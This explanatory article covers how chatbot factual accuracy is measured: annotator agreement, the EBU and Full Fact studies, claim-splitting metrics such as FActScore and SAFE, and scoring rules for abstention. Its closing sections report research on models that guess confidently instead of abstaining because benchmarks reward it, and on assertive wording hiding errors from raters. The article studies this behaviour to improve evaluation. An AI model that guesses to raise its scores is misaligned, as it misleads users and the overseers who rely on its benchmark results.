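Other schemes grade how serious an error is. In one study of health questions put to five chatbots in February 2025, researchers rated half the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The EBU told its journalists to choose "some issues" for minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader and "significant issues" for those that could. Adding up its published counts for the four assistants gives this distribution for factual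 accuracy, leaving aside the separate question about quotations:

| Rating | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 1,364 | 50.4% |
| Some issues | 840 | 31.0% |
| Significant issues | 464 | 17.1% |
| Don't know | 41 | 1.5% |

The inaccuracy rate is 17% if only significant issues count and 48% if minor ones count too. The rate therefore depends heavily on what each journalist thinks would mislead a reader.

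### Cohen's kappa

To find out how far labels depend on the person, researchers have two annotators label the same items and count how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time without detecting the same errors. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

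Suppose annotators A and B check the same 1,000 sentences. Each finds 50 errors, but only 20 of these are the same.

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: no error | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 920 = 940 sentences, so pₒ is 0.94. By chance, both would say "error" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the sentences and "no error" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which makes pₑ 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Despite the 94% agreement, each annotator missed 60% of the errors that the other found.

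If each annotator had instead marked half the sentences as errors, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88, so kappa values are hard to compare between sets with very different error rates.

In this example, the error rate also depends on how the researchers resolve disagreements. It is 2% if both annotators must mark a sentence for it to count as an error, 5% if the researchers rely on either annotator alone, and 8% if one mark is enough.

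Kappa measures consistency, not correctness, since annotators can share a mistake.

### Fact-checkers and journalists as annotators

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a large manual check of chatbots in 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team wrote benchmark answers and assessed the responses by hand on five criteria:

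- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the question is reworded.
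- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (a Turkish news item from TRT Haber, 15 October 2026) appears to describe this report and lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. However, some presented outdated information as current or missed a change of policy. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The chatbots were also inconsistent about naming sources, and one abandoned a coherent answer it had given before.

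Asking the same questions daily shows whether a chatbot's answers are stable, which a single test can't. Ten weeks of this produces about 1,540 responses per chatbot, but to only 22 questions. If a chatbot failed three of them, its failure rate would be 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 33%. That calculation assumes the questions are a random sample of what people ask, which they aren't. The report is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

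It is also hard to draw conclusions about hedging from the transparency ratings, because they combine hedging with three other behaviours. A chatbot that cites excellent sources but never expresses doubt could receive the same rating as one that cites poor sources but does express doubt.

An earlier Full Fact trial probably looked worse because of the questions it used. Full Fact (2026) had asked chatbots about fake content and false claims already circulating online, and several chatbots repeated misinformation even after the charity had published a fact-check. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial.

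The EBU study was broader. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions chosen from what audiences were asking. They worked in 14 languages and asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

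The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing, at 31%, followed by accuracy, including that of quotations, at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its responses, three times the rate of any other assistant, but all four had similar rates of accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

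The EBU gave the journalists written and video instructions, with examples of each rating, but its methodology includes no measure of inter-annotator agreement, so we can't tell how much of the difference between broadcasters or languages comes from the raters. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links. Hiding the assistants' names keeps journalists from favouring one of them, but they could still be strict with all four.

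The EBU did not rate hedging separately, but many journalists mentioned it in their comments. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, observed that assistants keep developing an answer after making a mistake. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini could not give a simple "we don't know". The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included some that individual broadcasters added.

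The BBC had run a smaller round on responses from December 2024, so it could compare its own results over six months. The share of responses with any significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), too large a drop to attribute to sampling error. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. Both comparisons are inexact because the questions differed and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round.

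When it published the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT the EBU had tested, with GPT-5 as the free default.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

An answer's tone can affect how carefully annotators check it. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed language models to write more or less assertive responses, had crowd workers mark the errors, and compared these labels with those of experts. The crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors when the response sounded assertive.

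The models are long out of date, but the weakness is in the readers, so testing newer models wouldn't remove it. It is a particular problem for research on hedging. Suppose two models make the same false claims, but one states them flatly and the other begins each with "I think". If annotators miss more of the flat ones, the model that hedges will appear less accurate, although it gave its readers more warning. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training models on human feedback makes them more assertive, so the bias may affect the models as well as their scores.

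Annotators could check claims separately from the original prose, with the hedges removed, and label the hedges in a second pass. This is more promising than hiding the model's name, which doesn't help because the tone is still in the text.

### Google's experiments with assisted raters

Jain and colleagues measured how often people get a fact-check right and whether an AI checker could help them. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to user prompts. More careful raters had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate, and the study used these labels as the reference. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Google had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

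The AI checker ran 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it broke the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The most common verdict became the sentence's label, and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict became the checker's confidence.

| Who labelled the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five or six people, unaided | 80.6% |
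| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided people on its 280 least confident sentences | 89.3% |
| AI checker, with people who saw its evidence on those 280 sentences | 91.3% |

The AI checker was more accurate than the crowd overall, similar to the result reported for SAFE, an earlier automatic checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, so sending just those sentences to people improved overall accuracy.

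The team then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to raters. A different group of about 72 people tried each one, and another group worked alone. On the 280 hard sentences, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the search results and selected quotations but no verdict. Only this kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

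When the AI was right, raters who saw the evidence along with the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But when the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working alone, so there was no overall gain. Raters who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the AI was right and did no worse than people working alone when it was wrong. In another version, raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither misled nor helped them.

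In a later round with the same pool of raters, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. People working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Jain and colleagues attribute this improvement to practice. Extra time may also have contributed, because raters completed about 13 sentences an hour in the later experiments, compared with 25 in the first.

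All these figures measure agreement with the reference labels, which also came from people. If a reference label was wrong, a rater who judged the sentence correctly lost credit. Raters also lost credit whenever they said they couldn't assess a sentence, so 75.1% somewhat understates how often they were right when they gave an answer.

### Checking with the answer in hand

Annotators can agree far more closely than these results suggest. HalluScore, the other Arabic set in the competition that Alansari and colleagues organised, contains 827 questions, each answered by 17 models. Two annotators labelled all 14,059 responses, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

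They had a much easier task than Google's raters, because they were given a verified answer and the evidence for it and mainly had to compare two texts. Google's raters had to work out what to search for, find a reliable page and decide whether it was enough to judge the sentence. A rough calculation puts the two studies on the same scale. If two raters are each right 75.1% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree on 63% of sentences. On a set with equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate labels, that is a kappa of about 0.25. Real raters tend to struggle with the same sentences, so their agreement is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to approach 0.94.

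HalluScore also keeps questions that consistently trigger hallucinations, so errors are common in the set. This avoids the low kappa that rare errors can produce.

Annotators sometimes have to use judgement even when they have a reference answer. For example, a model was asked in which year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answered "In the year 1945". According to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The annotators labelled the model's answer a hallucination. The year is correct, but the answer accepts the false premise about Cairo.

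The annotators also had to judge how confidently the model stated a false claim, labelling it a hallucination if the model presented it as fact and an ordinary error if the model hedged. The kappa values show that two people can apply this rule consistently when they have an answer key, but they don't measure how well people would agree on hedges alone, since most of the decisions may have involved no hedge.

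Annotators agree less when they have to make finer distinctions, even when they have a reference answer. For HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 on whether a response was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the detailed type. The annotators of TRIVIA+, who had no answer key, were individually about as accurate as Google's unaided raters.

### Expertise, time and cost

Specialists notice errors that a general reader would miss. In the EBU study, Perplexity generated the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy. Journalists at Czech Radio knew that the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Gemini generated the claim that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the ban applied to selling and supplying them. Both claims sound plausible, and a quick search could easily turn up a page that seems to support them.

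Specialists are scarce, and each covers only a few subjects. HalluTruthQA needed four, one each for Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. They verified the questions and reference answers, and trained assistants did most of the labelling. Checking an answer key is often a good use of an expert's time, because the key can be reused.

Without an answer key, collecting five or six ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours at the pace of Google's first group of raters. Having people check only the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, and showing them the AI's evidence, takes roughly 120 hours and gives better labels.

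The drawback of this saving is that nobody checks the sentences on which the AI is confident. Going by the published accuracy figures, the AI mislabelled about 125 of those 1,638 sentences, around three-quarters of the errors left in the best combined system. People would find these errors only by also checking a random sample of the confident verdicts. Researchers can then use that sample to correct the AI's overall error rate.

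## How is a long answer broken into claims and scored?

A single true-or-false label is too coarse for a long answer. In 2023, a biography written by ChatGPT contained about 35 separate claims on average. At that length, a model that gets 5% of its claims wrong and one that gets 20% wrong would both make at least one error in most of their biographies, so a pass-or-fail test would barely distinguish them. Labelling each sentence only partly solves this, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

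Both ChatGPT figures come from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced what became the standard remedy. An evaluator splits the response into atomic claims, checks each one against a named source, and reports the share that the source supports.

### FActScore

Let y be a response, A the list of atomic claims in it, and C the knowledge source. Then

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

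A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. Prompts on which it abstains drop out. The formula rests on three assumptions:

1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

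Here is a short biography of an invented chemist: "Ada Verlin was a Danish chemist. She was born in Aarhus in 1952 and studied in Copenhagen. In 1987 she won the Hartmann Prize for her work on glass." Suppose the encyclopedia matches this biography, except that it gives her birthplace as Odense and the year of the prize as 1989.

| Atomic claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Ada Verlin was Danish. | Yes |
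| Ada Verlin was a chemist. | Yes |
| Ada Verlin was born in Aarhus. | No |
| Ada Verlin was born in 1952. | Yes |
| Ada Verlin studied in Copenhagen. | Yes |
| Ada Verlin won the Hartmann Prize. | Yes |
| Ada Verlin won the Hartmann Prize in 1987. | No |
| Ada Verlin won the Hartmann Prize for her work on glass. | Yes |

The score is 6/8, or 75%. Only one of the three sentences is free of errors, so a sentence-level score would be 33%. The score also depends on how the splitter divides the text. If it had returned the prize and its year as one claim, the score would have been 5/7, or 71%.

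For the human study, three models wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. OpenAI's InstructGPT drafted the list of claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. Annotation cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of it, depending on which model wrote the biography. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

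| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant claims | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

We calculated the last row from the published label shares, which show that FActScore counts irrelevant claims as failures. This matters most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its score of 71.5% looks like an error rate of nearly 30%, but annotators found only about 12% of its claims unsupported.

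These models are long obsolete, but their results are still useful for designing tests. Scores fell steeply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and claims later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones. A test that uses famous people and short answers will therefore miss many errors.

Even biographies do not fully meet the first assumption. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims labeled unsupported and found that five were matters of opinion and annotators had mislabeled three.

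Because human checking is expensive, the team built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. The best variant came within two percentage points of the human score, although which variant was best differed between models. A close match on the total doesn't mean the individual verdicts are right, because a checker that accepts ten false claims and rejects ten true ones still reports the correct percentage.

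The automatic version used InstructGPT to split the text, but OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the method with open models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. They rescored biographies by ten models from the original study, and their scores correlated above 0.99 with the old ones. A high correlation was fairly easy to get because the original scores were widely spread, from about 17% to 73%. The new scores were much lower. GPT-4 received 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original automatic setups, so a FActScore is hard to interpret without knowing which models did the splitting and checking.

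### Rewarding longer answers

A model can raise its FActScore by saying less. An answer that says only "Ada Verlin was a Danish chemist" contains two supported claims and scores 100%. Min and colleagues therefore recommended publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the number of claims into the score. They developed it together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. A language model splits the response, rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, discards claims it considers irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. If S of the N claims are supported, and K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, then

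- precision P = S/N
- recall R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

Applied to Ada Verlin, the formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@2 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 2 of 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Full biography | 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Twice as long, same error rate | 12 of 16 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The choice of K decides whether the one-sentence answer ranks first or last. With K = 8, the longest answer scores highest even though it contains four false claims instead of two. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adopts the formula and sets K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses to that kind of prompt. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but adding a wordier model to the comparison can change another model's score.

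The recall term also measures only quantity. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Such an answer would still earn full recall if it contained enough other facts.

SAFE's developers reported that it labelled claims more accurately than crowd workers did. But they tested it only on FActScore's biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of answers.

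### Claims that nobody can check

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but most answers also contain advice, opinions, examples and figures of speech. FActScore and SAFE break all of this into claims. In Song and colleagues' tests, SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one description of Napoleon's last home into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is one of the best.

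VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each of which must describe one event or state, with any time and place details needed to identify it. The splitter uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the raters were looking for the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to minimise, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

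Even verifiable claims can be hard to verify. Annotators checked 320 claims that VeriScore had extracted against Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model could score 55% even if almost none of its claims were false.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, use a third label, "undecidable", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. FactBench consists of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, which the team selected because models had answered them badly. To measure how badly, they gave each response a hallucination score:

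H = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(verifiable claims)

The square root makes the score rise with length even when the share of unsupported claims stays the same. A response with 4 unsupported claims out of 16 scores 1, while one with 16 out of 64 scores 2. This is reasonable for finding prompts that lead to many unsupported claims, but poor for comparing a model that gives short answers with one that gives long answers. To compare models, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used the share of supported claims instead.

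Their checker also lowered scores for adjectives such as "well-known" and "exclusive", because they made claims undecidable. Llama 3.1 405B used more of these words than the 70B version, which is largely why it scored no better. A reader who saw only the final percentage might conclude that the larger model had less factual knowledge.

To validate the checker, annotators labelled 4,467 claims from 160 responses. Two people judged each claim and agreed 86% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. The new checker's results correlated better with the annotators' labels than FActScore's or SAFE's results did. However, the annotators could choose only "factual" or "other", so the comparison doesn't show whether people would apply the "undecidable" label to the same claims as the checker does.

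Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also scored the same responses with several methods. For GPT-4o's answers to the hardest prompts, the supported share was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with their own method and 87% with Factcheck-GPT, another automatic checker. Scores varied far more between methods than between the models they tested, so a score from one method can't be compared with a score from another.

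### How much should each claim count?

A wrong city of birth lowers all these scores as much as a wrong nationality does. In a medical answer, a dangerous dose would lower them no more than a wrong date. Equal weights have the advantage that annotators needn't agree on what is important. Filtering out trivial claims helps a little, but it doesn't give serious errors more weight. An evaluator who cares about harm could add a severity rating, as the EBU did in its study of news answers.

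Splitting also gives detailed statements more weight than plain ones, because they produce more claims. It has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. A splitter could divide it by state, then extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

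Extracted claims can be judged by three criteria. If the original text is true, the claims must be true (entailment). Together they must include everything checkable in the text (coverage), and each must keep the context that affects whether it is true (decontextualization). For example, if John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits that context and could be judged false because he opposes regulating AI. Three annotators marked which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, to provide a reference for coverage.

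*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to preserve context without letting one wrong detail make a whole claim count as unsupported. Its example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year would make all of it unsupported. TriQua stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker sees the full statement but scores each part separately, so if only the year is wrong, the score is 2/3.

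On 157 of the human-labelled ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with the human scores, depending on the language model used. This was only slightly higher than VeriScore's 0.88 to 0.89. TriQua's score for a single biography differed from the human score by about eight percentage points on average. The comparison may favour TriQua because the human scores, like TriQua's, were based on finely split claims.

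Splitting a claim into parts doesn't always help. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested short claims that came with their evidence, a language model did better when it checked each claim whole. After splitting, a true claim was rejected if even one of its parts was wrongly marked as unsupported.

The search query used to check a claim also affects the score. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write each claim together with a query for checking it. Searching with the claims instead of these queries lowered the detection score (F1) by almost five points. JointCQ's verdicts on whole responses matched the human labels for 74% of 1,000 English and Chinese answers, and for 81% of 206 answers in a second, Chinese set. Its main results counted unverifiable claims as free of hallucination, the opposite of VeriScore's rule.

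### True claims that add up to a false portrait

Claim-by-claim checking assumes that a paragraph is accurate if all its parts are. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that this can fail when a model combines facts about different people with the same name. Meta's open model Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim, even though the man it describes never existed.

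Their modified score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group's claims against only that page. The Hanley claims form one group, so either the swimmer's facts or the footballer's facts now fail the check.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people, and had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name. Three annotators labeled 300 of the biographies.

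| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages but worse at distinguishing between people who share a name. The test used only ambiguous names, so the gaps would be smaller for ordinary ones.

Splitting also removes the links between claims, and grouping by person doesn't restore them. As Chiang and Lee point out, Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but the first fact is not the reason for the second. If a sentence joined these facts with "because", a splitter that dropped the word would turn a nonsensical sentence into two true claims. An evaluator can guard against this by treating the causal link as a separate claim.

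### What splitting does to hedges

Suppose the biography had instead contained the sentence "Ada Verlin may have been born in 1952." A splitter asked for short factual statements can easily return "Ada Verlin was born in 1952." If the encyclopedia gives 1953, the model loses as much as if it had stated the wrong year without hedging. If the encyclopedia gives 1952, the model gets full credit despite its unnecessary hedge. A model that hedges exactly where it is unsure would then score the same as one that makes the same claims without hedging.

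Keeping "may" creates a different problem. If the encyclopedia gives 1953, one checker might reject "may have been born in 1952" because the year is wrong, while another might accept it because the sentence only raises a possibility. If checkers accept such sentences, a model could get a perfect score by hedging everything. As with human annotators, it is safer to check the claim without its hedge and judge the hedge separately.

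Related research suggests that language models often drop hedges when they reword text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, the expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the outputs. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one radiology report, chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

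Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The finding is relevant to methods like SAFE, in which a model rewrites the claims after extracting them.

Belem and colleagues used a language model to compare the certainty of paired texts, and checked its judgments against those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was about 0.25). The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The overall trend in the model's judgments is therefore more trustworthy than its judgment of any one sentence.

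In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), models condense text into facts for an AI agent's memory, a task closer to claim extraction than paraphrasing is. Several different extraction models dropped hedges. The paper also shows why a common quality check could miss the loss. The check converts texts to lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar these are. By this measure, versions of a sentence with "probably" or "might" were as close to the confident original as a confident paraphrase was.

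Two methods from 2026 probably differ in how well they protect hedges:

- Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, check each split automatically for compound claims, missing names or numbers, and duplicates, so a lost "may" would pass. They measure faithfulness by embedding similarity, which would probably miss it too. In their human evaluation, annotators compared 82 pairs of splits for overall faithfulness and usefulness, so it can't show how often hedges survived.
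- The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the extractor to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. The purpose is to stop it from silently correcting mistakes, but copying should also preserve hedges. The method extracts at most ten claims, however, so much of a long answer may go unchecked.

Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment criterion should catch a dropped hedge, since "may have been born in 1952" doesn't imply "was born in 1952". But a high average pass rate is weak evidence that hedges are kept. Two automatic judges rated between 98% and 99.6% of TriQua's claims as following from the original text. If only 2% of the claims in a test set come from hedged sentences, a splitter could drop every hedge and 98% of its claims could still pass. A more informative test would use only hedged sentences and have people count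 how many hedges the splitter keeps.

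## How are right, wrong and withheld answers combined into a score?

Once people or an automatic judge have labelled each answer right, wrong or withheld, the evaluator usually wants to combine the three counts into a single score. The formula used can change which model ranks first.

Two hypothetical models with the same knowledge receive the same 100 questions. Each answers 40 of them with fairly high confidence and gets 30 of those right. On the other 60, where a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, one model guesses and the other abstains.

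| | Always guesses | Often abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Withheld | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy (right / all questions) | **50%** | 30% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | **75%** |
| F1 | **50%** | 43% |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | **20** |

The guesser wins on accuracy and F1, and the abstainer wins on the other two measures.

Accuracy on attempted questions has an obvious weakness: a model that answers only the one question it is certain of scores 100%. SimpleQA's F1 is meant as a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which simplifies to

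F1 = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

F1 still favours a good deal of guessing. If a model attempts one more question with a chance p of being right, the top of the fraction grows by 2p on average and the bottom by 1, so the guess raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F1. The abstainer in the table would gain from any guess with more than a 21% chance of being right. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, a guess that is more likely right than wrong always helps.

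### Setting a price for errors

A penalised score makes the trade-off explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

| Penalty k | Answer only if the chance of being right is at least |
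|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

If each wrong answer loses k points, the two invented models score 50 − 50k (the guesser) and 30 − 10k (the abstainer), so the abstainer leads once k exceeds 0.5. At k = 0.5, answering a question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above one in three, which is the guesser's success rate on the questions that only it answered.

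With k = 4, the guesser scores −150 and the abstainer −10, so both do worse than a model that never answers. The abstainer loses points because it is right on only 75% of the questions it attempts, and it would need 80% to break even. A model's total is positive only if its accuracy on attempted questions exceeds k/(k + 1).

An evaluator can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions and nothing for wrong answers. A student who earns 75% of a mark for leaving a question blank should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as if blanks earned nothing and each error lost 3 marks. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule. Each question asks for three facts about a person or thing, worth one point each, and an abstention earns one point. A response with one correct fact and two false ones therefore scores the same as "I don't know".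 This is a mild deterrent to guessing, equivalent to k = 0.5 on a question with a single answer.

The right value of k depends on how much harm an error does, so no formula can supply it. Making up the weight limit for a lift could lead to an injury, whereas making up what an acronym stands for is a nuisance.

### The case against grading on accuracy alone

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy-only grading helps hallucination persist. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear just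 once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues blame much of training's failure to do this on how tests are scored. When a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining earns nothing, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so over time they select for guessing.

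The team examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

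Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a model that withholds answers would still lose points on the other benchmarks. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the prompt, along with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

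Stating the threshold removes the need to agree on a single value. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to report a probability, but its choices to answer or abstain have to be consistent with one.

It is hard to dispute that guessing raises a model's expected score when wrong answers aren't penalized. The claim that this scoring causes models to guess is less certain. A survey of benchmarks shows that developers have a reason to train models that guess, but it can't show how much of the guessing comes from that reason.

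### Testing the proposal

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) followed up with experiments on SimpleQA, one of which compared two OpenAI models that resemble the invented pair. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and withheld an answer on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

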